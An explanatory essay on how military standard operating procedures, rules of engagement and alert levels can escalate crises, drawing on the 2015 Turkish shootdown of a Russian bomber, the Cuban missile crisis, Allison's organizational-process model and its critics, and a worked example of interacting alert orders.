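# Organizational routines and standard operating procedures as causes of crisis escalation

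## What routines are and why armed forces depend on them

An organizational routine is a pattern of action, written down or not, that an organization repeats whenever a familiar situation arises. Armed forces have many routines, such as those for patrolling a border, loading weapons, raising readiness or challenging an intruder, and most were developed in calmer periods. When two states confront each other, their units keep following these routines, and the political leaders trying to manage the crisis often do not know what the routines involve. Since the late 1960s, some political scientists have argued that this can make a crisis more dangerous than any leader intended.

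On 24 November 2015 a Turkish F-16 fighter shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber near the border between Turkey and Syria. No NATO country had brought down a Russian jet in more than 63 years (Doğru and Güçlüten, 2022, *An Assessment of the Russian Jet Downed by Turkey*). The pilots were acting on standing rules. After Syria shot down a Turkish reconnaissance plane in June 2012, the Turkish government had tightened its orders so that its forces would treat any military aircraft approaching from Syria as a threat. The day after the 2015 shootdown, the Turkish military said that it had not known the bomber's nationality and that the rules "were automatically used" (Middle East Eye, *Turkey 'did not know jet was Russian', releases audio from incident*). The Russian government interpreted the shootdown as a deliberate decision. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov called it a "planned provocation" and said,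 "We have questions only about the Turkish leadership" (DW, 2015, *Russia*). Russia announced that it would send S-400 air-defence missiles to Syria and a guided-missile cruiser to the eastern Mediterranean, and that fighters would escort its bombers from then on.

Both governments had an interest in their version. The Russian defence ministry denied that the plane had entered Turkish airspace, though NATO announced that its own data pointed to a violation. Turkey had good reason to call the shot automatic if it wanted to calm a powerful neighbour. Two days after the shootdown, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan said that had Turkey known the plane was Russian, "maybe we would have warned it differently" (*Turkey would have acted differently if it had known jet was Russian*, The News International, 2015). Ahmet Davutoğlu, the prime minister at the time, later said that he had given the order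 himself in a written directive of 10 October, as a general instruction about no particular plane (*I ordered military to down any jet coming from Syria*, Hürriyet Daily News). The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs stated in *Downing of the Aircraft Which Has Violated the Turkish Airspace* that after Russian incursions on 3 and 4 October it had told the Russian ambassador about the pilots' standing orders. Lavrov was therefore partly right, because Turkey's leaders had decided weeks ahead that their pilots could shoot down such a plane. On the Turkish account, though, no leader decided that morning to shoot down this one.

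### Terms

A standard operating procedure, or SOP, is a written routine that specifies who does what when a stated condition is met. Turkey's directive on airspace violations is confidential, but Doğru and Güçlüten reconstruct its steps from published accounts. The unit on duty contacts the intruder and tells it to leave, while also informing higher command. If the intruder stays, fighters already in the air or waiting on the ground intercept it. If that fails, they may shoot it down.

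The directive is also an example of rules of engagement, the standing orders that set when and how a unit may use force. Many other procedures, such as the steps for refuelling a destroyer at sea, do not involve force. Rules of engagement often restrain soldiers, and Doğru and Güçlüten describe their purpose as keeping military force under political control.

Some actions are too complex for a single procedure. The political scientist Graham Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, explained what governments do as the output of their organizations' routines. He calls a rehearsed cluster of procedures for one complex action a program, and the limited set of programs that an organization has ready its repertoire. A repertoire can be short. Garthoff, Poole and Barlow (1992), in *A New Look at the Cuban Missile Crisis*, count three American plans for attacking Cuba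 in October 1962. Plan 312 was for air strikes, on anything from one anti-aircraft missile site to targets all over the island. Plan 314 was for a landing by sea and air within eighteen days of the order. Plan 316 used the same forces as Plan 314 after only five days, which the planners later extended to seven.

An alert level is a graded state of readiness with a prepared list of actions that units carry out when it is declared. The American scale runs from DEFCON (defense readiness condition) 5, the lowest, to DEFCON 1, the highest. Moving up a level might call crews back from leave, put armed bombers at the end of the runway and cut the time they need to take off. With one order, a commander can start people at dozens of bases working through their lists.

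A crisis is a confrontation in which leaders see a threat to something they value highly, have little time to respond, and think war is a real possibility. An example is two governments that are still talking while their armies, with all leave cancelled, face each other across a border.

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. In November 2010, for example, South Korean forces held a live-fire drill near Yeonpyeong, an island close to the tense sea border with North Korea. North Korean artillery then shelled the island, killing two marines and two civilians. Eurasia Review's *South Korea Holds Live-Fire Drill On Border Island* reports that the South Korean government described its drill as routine training, while the North Korean government claimed that the drill had provoked it and that it had fired in self-defence. The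 shelling was clearly escalation. The drill was too, if the North Koreans meant what they said, because one side's judgment is enough. The South Korean military continued the drills, and at a later one on the same island its spokesman promised more "on a regular basis".

### Why large forces cannot act without them

Allison uses American football to explain why routines are needed. A team has eleven players, and each attempt to move the ball forward lasts a few seconds. The attempt would fail if every player did what he thought the situation needed, or if everyone waited for the quarterback, who directs the attack, to tell him where to run. Instead, the quarterback calls a play that the whole team has practised, and each player already knows his part. This means the quarterback can't call a play the team hasn't rehearsed. Allison claims that a military operation works the same way with hundreds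 or thousands of people, so a leader can choose only from the programs that exist on the day.

On 20 October 1962 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara told the Navy to prepare a blockade of Cuba, and four days later the line was in place. Garthoff and colleagues list a force of two cruisers, an aircraft carrier, twenty-two destroyers and similar escorts, two oilers and an ammunition ship, with the ships on the line stationed 47 miles apart and search planes flying from bases as far away as Bermuda and the Azores. Vice Admiral Alfred Ward, who commanded the blockade, had taken over the fleet only on 20 October, and the staff captain who telephoned him about the move could not tell him why. A fleet can change commanders in the week of a blockade if its crews know how to keep station, challenge a merchant ship and refuel under way without asking the commander.

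The second reason armed forces depend on routines is lack of time. By Turkey's account, Turkish forces warned the Russian jet ten times in five minutes, and the jet then spent 17 seconds in Turkish airspace. No prime minister can hear the facts, consult his advisers and send an answer in that time. Unless someone has decided beforehand what the F-16 pilot may do, the pilot has to decide alone.

The pilot also knows very little. According to the Turkish military, its crews had a position, a heading and no reply on the radio, and did not know whose plane it was. A procedure lets the pilot act on those few facts. Allison argues that the rules therefore have to be simple, so that large numbers of ordinary people can learn them quickly and apply them without doubt to what he calls "basic stimuli".

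Allison argues that simple procedures, if they are suitable, produce better average performance than the same people could achieve by working out each case afresh with the same talent, time and resources. But cases without the standard features get a sluggish or unsuitable response. Turkey's rules called for an immediate answer to any threat on the border, according to *Turkey revised military engagement rules in 2012* (2015), an article in the pro-government Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah. Under those rules, Turkish forces had already brought down a Syrian helicopter, a Syrian fighter and an unidentified drone. They followed the same procedure when they shot down an aircraft belonging to Russia, a nuclear power. Doğru and Güçlüten defend that shootdown as lawful, but conclude that Turkey acted hastily and did not foresee the political and economic consequences.

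The football comparison is imperfect because a president, unlike a quarterback, has usually not practised any of the plays himself. On 16 October 1962, the first day of American deliberations over Cuba, President John F. Kennedy asked whether preparing an invasion would take one month or two. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, answered that if air strikes began on 21 October, troops could start landing on the 28th, twelve days after the conversation. Walter Poole, who recounts the exchange in his part of Garthoff and colleagues, takes the question as a sign that Kennedy had not been contemplating military action before he saw the photographs. It is also a sign of how little a leader may know about the military plans available to him when he needs them, even though Kennedy's secretary of defense had reviewed those plans with the chiefs two weeks earlier.

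### October 1962 in outline

More has been written about routines in the Cuban missile crisis than in any other crisis. In the summer of 1962, the Soviet Union secretly began shipping nuclear missiles to Cuba, just south of Florida.

- 14 October: a U-2, an American high-altitude reconnaissance plane, photographs missile sites in Cuba. Analysts recognise them the next day, and Kennedy hears of them on the morning of the 16th.
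- 22 October: Kennedy reveals the missiles in a broadcast speech and announces a naval "quarantine", a blockade confined to offensive weapons.
- 24 October: the quarantine comes into force at 10:00, Washington time.
- 27 October: two U-2 incidents happen on one day. A Soviet missile brings down one plane over Cuba and kills its pilot, and another U-2 strays into Soviet airspace in the far north-east.
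- 28 October: Moscow Radio broadcasts the decision of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to withdraw the missiles in return for an American pledge not to invade Cuba.

Kennedy worked through the crisis with the Executive Committee of the National Security Council (ExComm). Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, describes it as a secret advisory group that the president picked himself. One member recalled that its fifteen or so participants sat as individuals and did not speak for their departments. This led to open argument about what to do, but the departments and commands still carried out the decisions. Among them was the Strategic Air Command, which operated the US Air Force's long-range nuclear bombers and land-based intercontinental missiles.

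The Soviet force in Cuba was a full expeditionary army. Raymond Garthoff, in the opening paper of the collection by Garthoff and colleagues, puts it at about 42,000 men when the quarantine began, more than four times the American estimate of mid-October, with 36 medium-range missiles, their nuclear warheads and a large air-defence component. Its orders were to fight only if the Americans attacked, and not to fire the medium-range missiles without Khrushchev's specific authorization. Yet local air-defence commanders ordered the U-2 shot down on 27 October. Khrushchev had not approved this and at first assumed that the Cubans had fired. Garthoff cautions that most of what the Soviet side had disclosed by 1992 came from memoirs and officials' statements, with few archival documents to support it.

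Early accounts by Kennedy's associates presented the outcome of the Cuban missile crisis as a victory for brilliant crisis management. According to Morgan, historians now tend to see it as a dangerous draw that owed a good deal to last-minute compromise and luck. Scholars disagree about how much of the danger came from routines and how much from the two leaders' choices.

That dispute raises the general question of when routines move a crisis in a direction that leaders did not choose. People carried out the routines of 1962 and 2015, and each of them could in principle have stopped, as the Turkish pilot could have held his fire. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by a human operator, so no one is in the pilot's position. A second question is whether handing the routine to a machine changes the answer.

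## Allison's model of government action as organizational output

When a government does something surprising, most people ask what it was trying to achieve. Allison argued that nearly all foreign policy specialists do the same, usually without noticing that they have adopted a theory. They treat the country as one person who knows what he wants, lists the ways of getting it, works out the consequences of each and picks the best. Allison called this Model I, the rational-actor model. Alden (2017), in *Critiques of the Rational Actor Model and Foreign Policy Decision Making*, similarly describes a "unitary actor" that ranks its goals and looks for the most efficient means to them. An analyst who uses the model can work backwards from any action to a goal. If Soviet ships carry missiles to Cuba, for example, the analyst infers that the Soviet Union wanted something that missiles there could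 bring.

Allison offered two alternatives and illustrated them with a game of chess. A spectator who sees only the moves, on a screen, at first assumes that a single player is trying to win. After several games he notices that the king's rook, its bishop and their pawns keep repeating the same attack, and he begins to suspect that a loose alliance of organizations is playing, each moving its own pieces by its own routine. This is Model II, the organizational-process model. If he instead saw a black rook make a move that loses a knight and gains nothing except a guard for the "palace" on its side of the board, he might suspect that several players with different aims were bargaining over every move. This is Model III, bureaucratic politics. Policy in Model III comes out of a contest among officials, whereas in Model II staff doing their usual work in each organization can produce a combined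 result that nobody planned, without any contest.

Allison presented the models in a 1968 conference paper drawn from his doctoral thesis, then in a 1969 journal article and the 1971 book *Essence of Decision*. The historian Philip Zelikow co-wrote the second edition, published in 1999. Hoyt (2000), in *Bureaucratic Politics and the Foreign Policy Process*, considers that edition an update, at least in its treatment of Model III, with much new material on Cuba. For Model II, Allison borrowed from Herbert Simon, Richard Cyert and James March, who had studied how businesses and other organizations make decisions.

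### What leaders do not decide

Allison holds that government action is organizational output in three senses. The plainest is that members of organizations carry out the action. When China entered the Korean War in 1950, soldiers in platoons and companies advanced and fired as the Chinese army had drilled them. Allison thinks leaders can "trim the edges" of such behaviour and choose how to combine it, but that existing routines determine most of it.

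Routines also limit what leaders can choose, as Allison's football comparison suggests. China's leaders could decide to fight in Korea only because they had a trained and equipped army that could get there. Allison adds that leaders don't always realise they have no options beyond what existing forces and routines allow.

Allison's boldest claim is that organizations shape the question before a leader sees it, by noticing the problem, supplying the information and making the first moves. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's adviser and speechwriter, wrote that presidents rarely make decisions on a "clean slate". Allison goes further and calls the leaders' formal choice "almost always anti-climactic".

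Any theory has to accept that soldiers do the shooting. Allison's more controversial claim is that the details of what soldiers do reveal little about their leaders' intentions, so an analyst who reads a subtle plan into them will be misled. In a crisis, the adversary reads them this way, as Lavrov did when he called the 2015 shootdown planned.

### How an organization handles a problem

Governments divide problems among departments and agencies. In the United States, the State Department handles diplomacy, the Defense Department handles military security and the CIA handles intelligence. Specialists can give each part of a problem more attention than any leader could, but they also gain the power to decide which issues deserve notice and which responses to prepare. Few important problems fit within one department, so leaders have to coordinate organizations that are partly independent.

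Each organization comes to see the world through its own part of the problem. Allison describes an Air Force whose officers win promotion by years of service to its mission, spend their days with other airmen and study enemy aircraft. He thinks its constant search for a new manned bomber is predictable. He also argues that such an organization mostly tries to avoid discomforts, such as a smaller share of the military budget, and pursues few positive goals. The Air Force's outburst over the first Kennedy budget, which gave it about 4 percent more money but a smaller share of defence spending, puzzled civilians in the Pentagon. When avoiding one discomfort conflicts with avoiding another, the organization deals with them one at a time, as problems arise.

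Organizations do their daily work through standard operating procedures and programs. This matters in a crisis because, Allison argues, people cannot substantially change a program in the situation that calls for it, and the more people an action involves, the more the program determines what happens. He therefore calls organizations "blunt instruments" and expects plans to fail when they require several organizations to act together with great precision. Organizations are also slow to drop a program whose disadvantages have come to outweigh its benefits.

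When a situation fits no procedure, staff search for a solution, but Allison thinks they search narrowly, looking first near the symptom and then near whatever they are already doing. In March 1940 General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, asked for a branch within Army intelligence that would evaluate information. The intelligence staff grew, but most of the new people joined the existing work against espionage, and at the end of 1941 Army intelligence was still concerned almost solely with subversion.

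Organizations also avoid uncertainty. They try to make the future predictable through agreed budget shares with other departments, treaties with allies and tacit conventions with enemies, rather than estimating how likely various futures are. Where no agreement is possible, they pick a few standard scenarios and prepare for those. The Tactical Air Command, the part of the US Air Force that flew fighters, designed planes and trained pilots to fight enemy aircraft. Allison observes that the more probable task of supporting ground troops in Vietnam had little effect on the scenario it prepared for.

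Learning is slow for the same reasons. As an organization repeatedly searches for solutions to a new problem, it gradually develops a standard procedure for it. Dramatic change requires an undeniable failure, after which outsiders demand reform, insiders resist less, and people committed to change replace some of the leaders. The border rules that Turkey tightened in 2012 after losing a plane fit this pattern. The drawback is that Turkey adopted them in response to Syria, and in 2015 its pilots applied them to a Russian bomber.

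Applying his model to nuclear war, Allison argued that the probability of an attack depends less on the balance of forces than on who is physically able to launch a rocket, what troops do when their commanders raise the alert, and where the weapons are. On this view, two governments that both want peace could still be endangered by their own alert programs. He thought the Russian tsar had failed to understand this danger when he ordered mobilization in 1914.

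### Predicting today from yesterday

Allison derives a rule of inference from these parts. The best explanation of what an organization does at time t is what it was doing at t−1, and the best prediction of what it will do at t+1 is what it is doing at t. A Model II analyst therefore explains an action by looking for the routine that was already there, rather than for a goal as a Model I analyst would.

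Allison's main illustration is the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the American naval base in Hawaii, on 7 December 1941. He takes the facts from Roberta Wohlstetter's history of the intelligence failure. Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, had received a war warning on 28 November, as well as personal warnings from Admiral Harold Stark in Washington. Kimmel also knew that the Japanese had made a very unusual change of codes and ordered their embassies to destroy code machines and secret papers, and that the local Japanese consul was burning documents.

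If Kimmel's command at Pearl Harbor was honest and competent, a Model I (rational actor) analyst would expect the fleet to be out of the harbour, aircraft to be patrolling around the island, the emergency warning centre to be staffed, and the Navy to have notified the Army under their joint defence plan. None of these had happened, so the analyst has to suppose mass incompetence or a conspiracy. Allison's explanation is that the Navy behaved on 7 December almost exactly as it had on the previous two days.

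The example is persuasive about the American side but less so about the Japanese, whose attack on 7 December did not continue what they had been doing the day before. Allison's rule also has a looser form, which requires only that an organization was doing something similar the day before or had an established routine for doing it. The Japanese attack fits this form because crews had rehearsed it, just as the Chinese army had drilled before it crossed into Korea. But the looser form predicts much less. An observer can use it to identify an attack as something a navy could do, but not to predict whether or when it will happen. The looser form is often the relevant one in crises, since an alert or an interception is a program that units have practised but seldom carry out in earnest.

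Allison was more cautious about his theory than many who cite it. He called its propositions "tendencies" and compared them to the rule that solids expand when heated, which holds for some solids but not others. In the 1969 article, he described his case studies as "primarily exercises in hypothesis generation rather than hypothesis testing".

### Simple rules and complicated behaviour

Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, admired Allison's book but found it hard to say what Model II assumes. Allison describes organizations as merely following procedures, but he also describes them fighting over territory and steering leaders towards the options they prefer, which is Model III behavior. Bendor and Hammond suggest separating the two models by studying organizations whose members all want the same thing. Coordination is difficult even then, because different people see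 different parts of the situation and must decide whom to tell. A crisis can therefore go wrong even when every general obeys orders.

Their first target is Allison's step from simple rules to simple, predictable behaviour. Suppose that a headquarters sends some share of its patrols to a northern sector each week, and that a fixed rule sets the share from last week's. Write x(t) for the share in week t, a number between 0 and 1. The rule is

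x(t+1) = k · x(t) · (1 − x(t))

where k is a constant between 0 and 4. The patrols are only an illustration. Bendor and Hammond give the equation on its own, with k = 3.7 and a starting value of 0.4. The next value is 3.7 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.888. Put 0.888 back into the rule, and the one after is 3.7 × 0.888 × 0.112 = 0.368. The next eight are 0.8605, 0.4441, 0.9134, 0.2926, 0.7658, 0.6636, 0.8259 and 0.5319.

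The sequence looks random, but the previous week's share completely determines the next. An observer who used Allison's rule and predicted that each week would be like the last would be wrong by about 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even an observer who knew the written rule would need an exact starting value. Starting at 0.401 instead of 0.4 changes the tenth new value from 0.532 to 0.592, a gap sixty times as large as the initial one.

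Such equations matter only if organizations follow something like them, and Bendor and Hammond say they are not claiming that any agency does. A headquarters that wants regular patrols will write a regular schedule. Some of their other examples are more realistic. A disaster-relief agency may have a script for everything, but what it does this week depends on whether there was an earthquake, so last week's actions are a poor guide. Similarly, an air-defence battery can track aircraft for years under one fixed rule and then shoot one down under the same rule.

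Experience can also make behaviour irregular. In another of their examples, an official has two methods, one that works 80 percent of the time and one that works 60 percent. Each success makes him more inclined to use the same method again, and each failure makes him less so. By their formula, he will still use the worse method about a third of the time in the long run, because the better one sometimes fails. Someone who maximised his chances would settle on the better method and become easier to predict.

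Allison's own comparison to chess also weakens his argument. Chess has six kinds of piece, each with a few legal moves, yet no player will ever exhaust the possible games. A navy has more kinds of unit and operates in more varied conditions. Where there are very many rules, as in tax law, several may apply to one case, and an outsider who has read them all may not know which one an official will use.

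This criticism shows that the rule of inference does not always hold, but it does not refute the claim that routines produce the behaviour. It also makes the role of routines in a crisis more worrying in one respect. If simple procedures reliably produced simple behaviour, a president could predict what his forces would do by reading the manuals. Because they don't, procedures that he has read and approved may interact in ways that surprise him.

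### Limited people, less limited organizations

Allison also argues that organizations have limited knowledge and attention because people do. Bendor and Hammond agree that people are limited in this way but deny that it follows that organizations are too. One person can attend to one thing at a time, but an organization can assign a different specialist to each part of a problem. It can also employ people from different professions, so an idea that seems bizarre to an engineer may be routine for an environmental analyst.

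An organization can also duplicate work to make success more likely. While building the Polaris missile, the US Navy had several teams develop the same key component independently, so that at least one would finish on time. If each of n teams succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With four teams that each have a 50 percent chance, the Navy would have a 94 percent chance.

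A large organization can be more reliable than its members when only one team needs to succeed, but in a crisis leaders may need every unit to avoid an incident. If each of a hundred units independently has a 1 percent chance of a dangerous incident, the chance of at least one is about 63 percent.

Dividing up the work does not expand the attention of the person at the top. An organization may collect far more information than any individual could, but the president still has to absorb the part that bears on his decision. Bendor and Hammond themselves note Simon's view that attention is often the bottleneck.

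Their last point about Model II is that Allison compares organizations with a perfectly rational actor, which makes them look clumsy. Simon started from the limits of individual people. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947) he argued that an isolated individual can't be highly rational, because he would have too many alternatives to explore and too much to learn about each. Organizations help him by supplying information and training. Simon wrote that habit "permits attention to be devoted to the novel aspects of a situation", and he thought that organizational routine does the same for a group. His examples include a football team and an army battalion, so he and Allison drew opposite lessons from much the same material.

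Bendor and Hammond ask how well the United States could have photographed the missiles, run the blockade and delivered Kennedy's messages in 1962 if it had had to invent every procedure on the spot. It would surely have done much worse. They concede that Allison mentions the efficiency of routines, but he spends most of his effort on the unusual cases that routines handle badly. Simon's argument does not explain away those cases, because a procedure can be the best available way to handle a thousand aircraft and still be the reason a pilot fires at the wrong one. But it does mean that an analyst who shows that a routine performed badly still has to say what people with limited cognitive capacity would have done without it.

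The comparison was also unfair because Allison used a weak version of the rational actor model, in which the actor has full information and ignores the fact that others are making choices too. Bendor and Hammond illustrate the problem with a small game. The Soviet Union wants to place missiles in Cuba only if the Americans are not watching closely, while the Americans want to spend resources on close surveillance only if the missiles are coming. No fixed pair of choices is stable, so two fully rational governments would each act partly at random to keep the other guessing. A rational actor model that includes this kind of strategic interaction can explain such behaviour, so a government that looks inconsistent is not automatically evidence for Model II.

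### Leaders who choose and override

Other critics think that Allison makes presidents too weak. Stephen Krasner argued this in a 1972 article with "Allison Wonderland" in its title, and Robert Art did so a year later. Both criticized Model III more than Model II. According to Krasner, whom Bendor and Hammond quote, a president who gives an issue time and attention "can compel the bureaucracy to present him with alternatives". He argues that even when the president is not watching, officials know what he wants and fear his anger. Art adds that a president whose senior advisers disagree has more freedom to do as he likes.

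Hoyt concludes that Kennedy chose the blockade himself in 1962 and that ExCom only advised him. He counts David Welch, who reviewed both of Allison's alternative models in 1992, among those who found that Model III fits the crisis poorly. Art and Welch also complained that Allison lets so many things influence an official's position that nobody can predict when the interests of the official's organization will decide it.

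One objection to Model II is that leaders choose which routines run and can stop the ones they dislike. Allison had partly conceded this, writing that leaders can "substantially disturb, but not substantially control" what large organizations do. He also quoted Franklin Roosevelt's complaint that changing the Navy was like punching a feather bed. But a complaint about peacetime reform is weak evidence about crises, when a president may speak directly to the admiral.

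Bendor and Hammond report that Wilfrid Kohl, in a 1975 test of several models of how presidents work with their subordinates, found bureaucratic politics mostly where the president and his aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear view of it. If the same holds for routines, Allison was right about the many procedures that leaders are not thinking about, but wrong to call their choice an anticlimax, at least on the few questions that fill their days. His claim about options also holds in the short run. A president can demand a new alternative, as Krasner argues, but if it involves thousands of people, they need time to prepare and rehearse it.

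Organizations can also fail to carry out orders. After the war warning of 27 November 1941, General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the American forces in the Philippines, ordered his heavy bombers moved to a safer field. The move was still not complete when the Japanese attacked the islands, although the defenders had nine hours' warning. On Allison's reading, the Army had kept doing what it knew how to do, which was to reinforce the island.

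## When a routine counts as the cause of escalation

An analyst who blames a routine for escalation has to show how it changed what the other side did. Armed forces follow procedures constantly, and an adversary never notices most of them. In December 1941, American routines left Kimmel's ships and MacArthur's bombers exposed, but they did not provoke the Japanese, who had already decided to attack.

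The claim that a routine caused escalation has four conditions that an analyst can check in any crisis. They are reconstructed from Allison's model of government action as organizational output and from later work on crises that leaders struggled to control, not taken from any one author's list.

1. An organization had fixed the action in advance, in a written order or by established practice.
2. The leaders did not order the action for this crisis and did not foresee it.
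3. The adversary saw the action.
4. The adversary either took it as something the leaders intended or answered it with a routine of its own.

This invented example meets all four. A president puts his air force on alert because he fears a surprise raid. Under a standing order that he has never read, the army's rocket brigade leaves its barracks and hides in the forest whenever the air force goes on alert. The neighbouring country's satellites photograph the empty barracks. Its generals conclude that the president is about to launch, and they get their own rockets ready.

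The president gave an order, and the dispersal followed from it. But he did not know what else his order would set off, and that is enough for the routine to count as the cause. The conditions concern causes, so they do not depend on whether he should have known, though a president may well deserve blame for failing to ask.

A routine action can escalate a crisis without the adversary's leaders seeing it, if a radar crew sees it and follows its own orders. If the leaders do see it, they may mistake a precaution for preparation for an attack. Hermann's late-1980s study, *Crisis Stability in Soviet-American Strategic Relations*, gives the examples of moving troops forward, sending bombers to the points where they wait for a final order, and tightening communications security. Each can look prudent to the side that does it and threatening to the other. Misreading can also trigger routines. Russia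 Matters describes a clash in which each side thought it was only reacting and credited the other with far more ambitious aims than it had. Once both believed that the other had deliberately started a major operation, they carried out contingency plans prepared earlier.

Routine-driven escalation is one form of what Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, calls inadvertent escalation, which results from "military operations or threats that are not intended to be escalatory". Inadvertent escalation can also result from operations that leaders order themselves. Posen (1992), in *Inadvertent Escalation*, argues that pressure to use nuclear weapons can naturally accompany conventional warfare. A president might personally order the bombing of an airfield without realising that the enemy also keeps nuclear bombers there. The enemy might then escalate, even though no routine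 on the president's side had surprised him.

Escalation can also stop well short of war. *Wars Are Not Accidents*, from MIT's Center for International Studies, accepts that provocative incidents can escalate a crisis, but argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few wars have begun without policymakers' authorization. This is a good objection to the idea that routines start wars by themselves, but a weaker one to the idea that a routine can bring leaders to authorize a war they would have preferred to avoid.

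### Threats, disobedience, faults and misjudgments

Accounts of unintended war often mention routines alongside other dangers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2024), a Washington think tank, mentions Cold War fears of weapon malfunctions, false alarms and unauthorized actions by officers, as well as the long debate over whether mobilization plans led Europe into war in 1914. These dangers have different causes and need different remedies. We can distinguish them by changing one detail of the rocket example at a time.

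If the president tells the brigade to leave in daylight so that the neighbour's satellites will see it, the departure is a deliberate threat, even when the crews follow the same manual as before. The neighbour's generals would be right to think it was intentional.

If the president has ordered the brigade to stay in its barracks and its commander takes the rockets out anyway because he thinks the president is weak, he is disobeying. Satellite photographs would look the same if he were following an order that the president had never read, but stricter discipline would stop only the disobedient commander.

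If a short circuit during maintenance ignites a rocket's motor and the rocket lands across the border, the cause is an equipment failure, because nobody had planned the launch. If the short circuit sounds the dispersal siren instead, the fault sets off a routine, and the crews leave because their manual tells them to. In a graver case that Acton describes, a state that fears losing its communications may authorize commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they lose contact with national leaders. A commander could then mistake a local breakdown for an attack. The breakdown could lead to an authorized launch only because of the standing permission. Acton also points out that operators may be tempted to blame a cyberattack when their own system fails, particularly if their superiors would otherwise hold them responsible.

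The last alternative is a misjudgment by a leader who knew the facts. The president knows that the brigade will leave and that the satellites will see it, and he approves because he expects the neighbour to regard it as a precaution. He is wrong about the neighbour, but his own forces do nothing he did not expect. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, counts misperceptions of an adversary's intentions and capabilities among those most relevant to war, and traces how they can lead to war, for example through conflict spirals or pre-emptive strikes. A routine can start the same kind of spiral. In the original version of the rocket example, the neighbour's generals misperceive the president's intentions because of an action he did not know about.

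Some cases are harder to classify, such as when a leader knows the procedure but not its timing. Suppose the president remembers the dispersal order from a briefing a year ago but believes the brigade needs two days to get ready. The army has since cut this to three hours. He raises the alert in the morning, planning to explain the rockets to the neighbour's foreign minister over dinner, but the brigade has left its barracks by lunchtime.

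Whether the routine caused the escalation then depends on what alarmed the neighbour. If its generals would have reacted the same way after hearing the explanation, the president misjudged them. If they reacted because the rockets disappeared without warning, the routine was a cause, because the president had not foreseen this. Turkey's leaders were in a similar position in 2015, because they had approved the rules in advance but did not know when a pilot would apply them.

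### Two standing orders that meet

A routine on one side may be harmless until it interacts with a routine on the other. The numbers in the following illustration are invented. Countries A and B each have five alert levels, and both start at level 1, which is the lowest, unlike on the American scale. The two sides move in turn, and each move takes 3 hours. Every 12 hours, leaders on both sides learn what their forces are doing and can change it. Between these reviews, the forces follow their standing orders. Just after a review, an aircraft strays across the border, and B makes the first move by going to level 2.

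What happens next depends on whether each country's forces have standing orders to match the other side's level or to go one level above it.

| Hours after the intrusion | Both go one above | A matches, B goes one above | Both match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | B to 2 | B to 2 | B to 2 |
| 6 | A to 3 | A to 2 | A to 2 |
| 9 | B to 4 | B to 3 | no further move |
| 12 | A to 5 | A to 3 | |
| 15 | | B to 4 | |
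| 18 | | A to 4 | |
| 21 | | B to 5 | |

If each side responds one level above the other, A reaches level 5, the highest, in 4 moves. This takes 12 hours, so the leaders' next review comes too late to stop the escalation. If A only matches B's level, B still reaches level 5, but it takes 7 moves, and the leaders can intervene at 12 hours, when both sides are at level 3. If both sides only match, the escalation stops after 2 moves.

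The outcome depends on how the two orders combine, so neither side can predict it from its own order alone. If B's order is to go one level above A, an order to match B takes A to level 5, one move after B gets there. A planner in A might still think the order to match is safe, because it never puts A ahead. B's order sounds aggressive, but B would stop at level 2 if A did not respond at all.

Leaders on one side can stop the escalation by suspending their own order. If A's leaders checked at 6 hours, when A was at level 3, and froze their forces there, B would go to level 4 and then stop. De-escalating is harder. If both sides are at level 2 and B's leaders order a return to level 1, B's order to match will send its forces back up unless the leaders cancel that order too. Stepping down first also leaves a side more vulnerable for a time, according to Hermann.

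Hermann worried about this kind of escalation between the superpowers, though it had not happened when he wrote. The United States had raised the alert level of its strategic forces worldwide three times, but the Soviet Union had mostly not responded and appeared never to have put all of its own strategic forces on higher alert. Hermann feared that a Soviet Union with roughly equal nuclear forces would no longer let an American alert go unanswered.

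Time matters as well as the content of the orders. The review interval is the time between two occasions on which leaders learn what their forces are doing and can change it. The number of moves that can happen between reviews is

moves between reviews = review interval ÷ reaction time

With 12 hours between reviews and 3 hours per move, there is time for 12 ÷ 3 = 4 moves, exactly enough for the fastest climb. If the leaders reviewed events every 3 hours, they would see each move before the next. If each move instead took one second, there would be time for 43,200 moves between the 12-hour reviews. Two sides that each went one level above the other would finish the climb in 4 seconds, and the leaders would hear of it almost 12 hours later.

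A high ratio doesn't cause escalation by itself. Two sides that match each other stop after 2 moves, whether a move takes three hours or one second. The ratio measures how far a bad pair of orders can run before anyone in authority can correct it. It is also calculated as if leaders check in only at fixed times, whereas an officer who sees the alert rising may telephone them early. An early call helps when a move takes hours, but not with systems like the space-based missile defences that the United States was considering in the 1980s. Hermann noted that these would have had three to five minutes to detect enemy missiles, track them and fire at them, which left room for "only the most superficial human decision participation, if any at all".

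### Testing the claim on a real crisis

To apply the conditions to a past crisis, a researcher has to find out what the leaders knew, what their forces' orders contained, and whether the crisis would have gone differently without the routine.

Minutes and briefing papers from the time are better evidence of what leaders knew than memoirs, because a leader looking back may want to appear innocent of a provocation, or else in full control. But a briefing paper doesn't prove that the leader read it, and the leader's actions at the time can be more revealing. If the president in the rocket example offers to keep his rockets in their barracks when they have already been gone for several hours, he almost certainly did not know about the dispersal order.

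The researcher needs the exact wording of the order in force on the day. An order that a brigade "will" disperse settles the action in advance. If the wording is "may", the commander made a choice, and the researcher has to explain that too. Some routines are unwritten, so the evidence is what the unit did on earlier occasions. A brigade that left its barracks during each of the last six alerts was probably following a routine. An irregular record is harder to interpret because, as Bendor and Hammond showed, a fixed rule can produce irregular behaviour.

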